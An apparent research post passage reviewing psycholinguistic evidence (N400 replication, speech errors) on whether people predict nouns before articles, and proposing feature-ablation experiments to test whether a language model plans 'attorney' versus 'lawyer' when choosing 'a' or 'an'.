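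DeLong and colleagues measured the N400, a negative voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller when the word is easier to process. They estimated how predictable each word was by asking other people to continue the sentences. The more predictable the article, the smaller its N400. They concluded that readers make a weighted guess, activating upcoming words in proportion to their probability.

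The statistical support was weak. The analysis reduced data from 32 readers and 80 sentences to ten averages, one for each range of predictability. The highest range held about 4% of the data and the lowest held 37.5%. At one electrode, the correlation was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92.

Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 readers in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (2018). The noun effect replicated clearly. The voltage differed by 2.22 microvolts between a completely unexpected noun and a fully expected one. For articles the difference was 0.29 microvolts, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.67. With the original method of analysis, no laboratory found the article effect where DeLong and colleagues had found it, and in most laboratories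 the trend went the other way. Nieuwland and colleagues concluded that the article effect may exist but is probably far smaller than first reported.

The review *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* cites both the original finding and a reanalysis of its data, and argues that differences in method and analysis may make the replication less reliable. It also discusses an earlier study that failed to find the effect. Some of the other sentences in that study were implausible or ungrammatical, so readers may have stopped relying on the article.

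A small effect would make sense even if readers do predict nouns. "An" doesn't rule out "kite", because the sentence can continue with "an old kite". Yan and colleagues estimated that in writing, another word usually comes between the article and the noun, so an unexpected article gives readers little reason to give up on the noun they predicted.

Even a solid graded effect wouldn't establish a weighted guess, because it could come from readers who each commit to one noun. If 60% of readers expected only a kite and 40% only an airplane, the average response would fall between those of the two groups. Haeuser and Borovsky (2025), in *Got it right up front?*, tested competition between nouns more directly. They timed people reading German, where the article depends on the noun's gender, and measured how much more expected one likely noun was than another. They report further evidence that readers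 predict several nouns in parallel and to different degrees.

All of these experiments are about reading, but someone who wants to say "accountant" knows the noun before saying "an" and doesn't have to guess it. In *Back to the Future*, Upadhye and Futrell (2025) write that speakers can draw on words they have planned as well as words they have said, and may plan words in a different order from the one they say them in. In their study of natural speech, a wrong word was more likely to slip out if it was predictable from the words already said, and less likely if it was predictable from the words still to come.

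A language model produces sentences, as a speaker does, but it is trained to predict other people's text, as a reader might. At "is", any message it has is computed from the text so far. The experiments on reading are therefore the closer comparison, but their results are too uncertain to indicate what to expect from a model.

### A test with two rival nouns

Most of the available prompts have one strongly expected noun, and the two hypotheses are hardest to tell apart in such cases. A better test would use prompts where two nouns fit equally well but take different articles. For example, "Someone who represents clients in court is" could be followed by "an attorney" or "a lawyer".

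Researchers could first measure each noun's probability in a version of the prompt that ends in "is their", which doesn't require a choice between "a" and "an". By varying the description, they could collect prompts in which "attorney" leads "lawyer" by 60 to 40, 75 to 25 and 90 to 10, and other nouns have negligible probability. They would then restore the original ending and record the probability of "an", the activity of each noun's features, and the effect of zeroing each noun's features separately. Because the two words overlap in meaning, the researchers should zero only features that raise the score of one and not the other.

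Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest a further possibility. In their models, only the features of nouns that take "an" had much effect, as if the model wrote "a" by default. The table includes this as a separate case:

| Hypothesis | Noun features at "is" | Probability of "an" at 60/40, 75/25 and 90/10 | After zeroing "attorney" | After zeroing "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct association | none needed | about 60%, 75%, 90% | no change | no change |
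| Weighted guess | both, following the odds | 60%, 75%, 90% | near 0 | near 100% |
| Commitment | "attorney" far ahead, even at 60/40 | near 100% each time | near 0 | no change |
| Default "a" | "attorney" matters, "lawyer" doesn't | rises with the odds, perhaps too low | near 0 | no change |

Zeroing the favorite, which is roughly what Hanna and Ameisen did, gives the same result in the last three rows. Zeroing the runner-up is more informative, because removing "lawyer" should make "an" more likely only if the model is making a weighted guess. The effect should be largest when the two nouns are close in probability, with a rise of 40 percentage points at 60/40 and only 10 at 90/10.

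The features' activity would fit a weighted guess equally well if it rose with the logit difference between " an" and " a" instead of matching the percentages exactly. The logit for " an" is higher by 0.41 when the split is 60/40 in its favor, by 1.10 at 75/25 and by 2.20 at 90/10.

Researchers should also test prompts that make "lawyer" more likely than "attorney". If they plot the probability of "an" against the share of "attorney", a weighted guess gives a straight diagonal line, while commitment gives a sudden step near 50%. A default toward "a" would push the curve down. They would have to inspect prompts one by one, because steps at slightly different points would average out to a slope, as with the committed readers. Inspecting single prompts is easier with a model than with people, because a model gives an exact probability for each one.

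Adding a third noun would allow a test that doesn't require access to the model's features. Suppose the model gives "attorney" a probability of 40%, "lawyer" 35% and "barrister" 25%. A model committed to "attorney" would write "an", while one making a weighted guess would give "a" a probability of 60%, because "lawyer" and "barrister" both take "a".

To test whether the expected noun persists, the researchers could force "a" in the prompts where "attorney" leads and zero the "attorney" features only at "is". If the model often writes "attorney" after "a" but stops when they zero those features, it must have carried the noun forward. If zeroing them makes no difference, it probably worked out the noun again from the description.

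The last version would put an adjective before the noun. Suppose "attorney" has a probability of 90% and "lawyer" 10%, and example sentences in the prompt make the model add "skilled" half the time, whichever noun follows. The probability of "an" should then be half of 90%, or 45%, so "a" is more likely even though "attorney" is still 90% likely. Zeroing the features for "skilled" should bring "an" back to 90%. A model that ties the article to the noun alone would favor "an" even with the example sentences, and would then have to drop the adjective or write "an skilled attorney".
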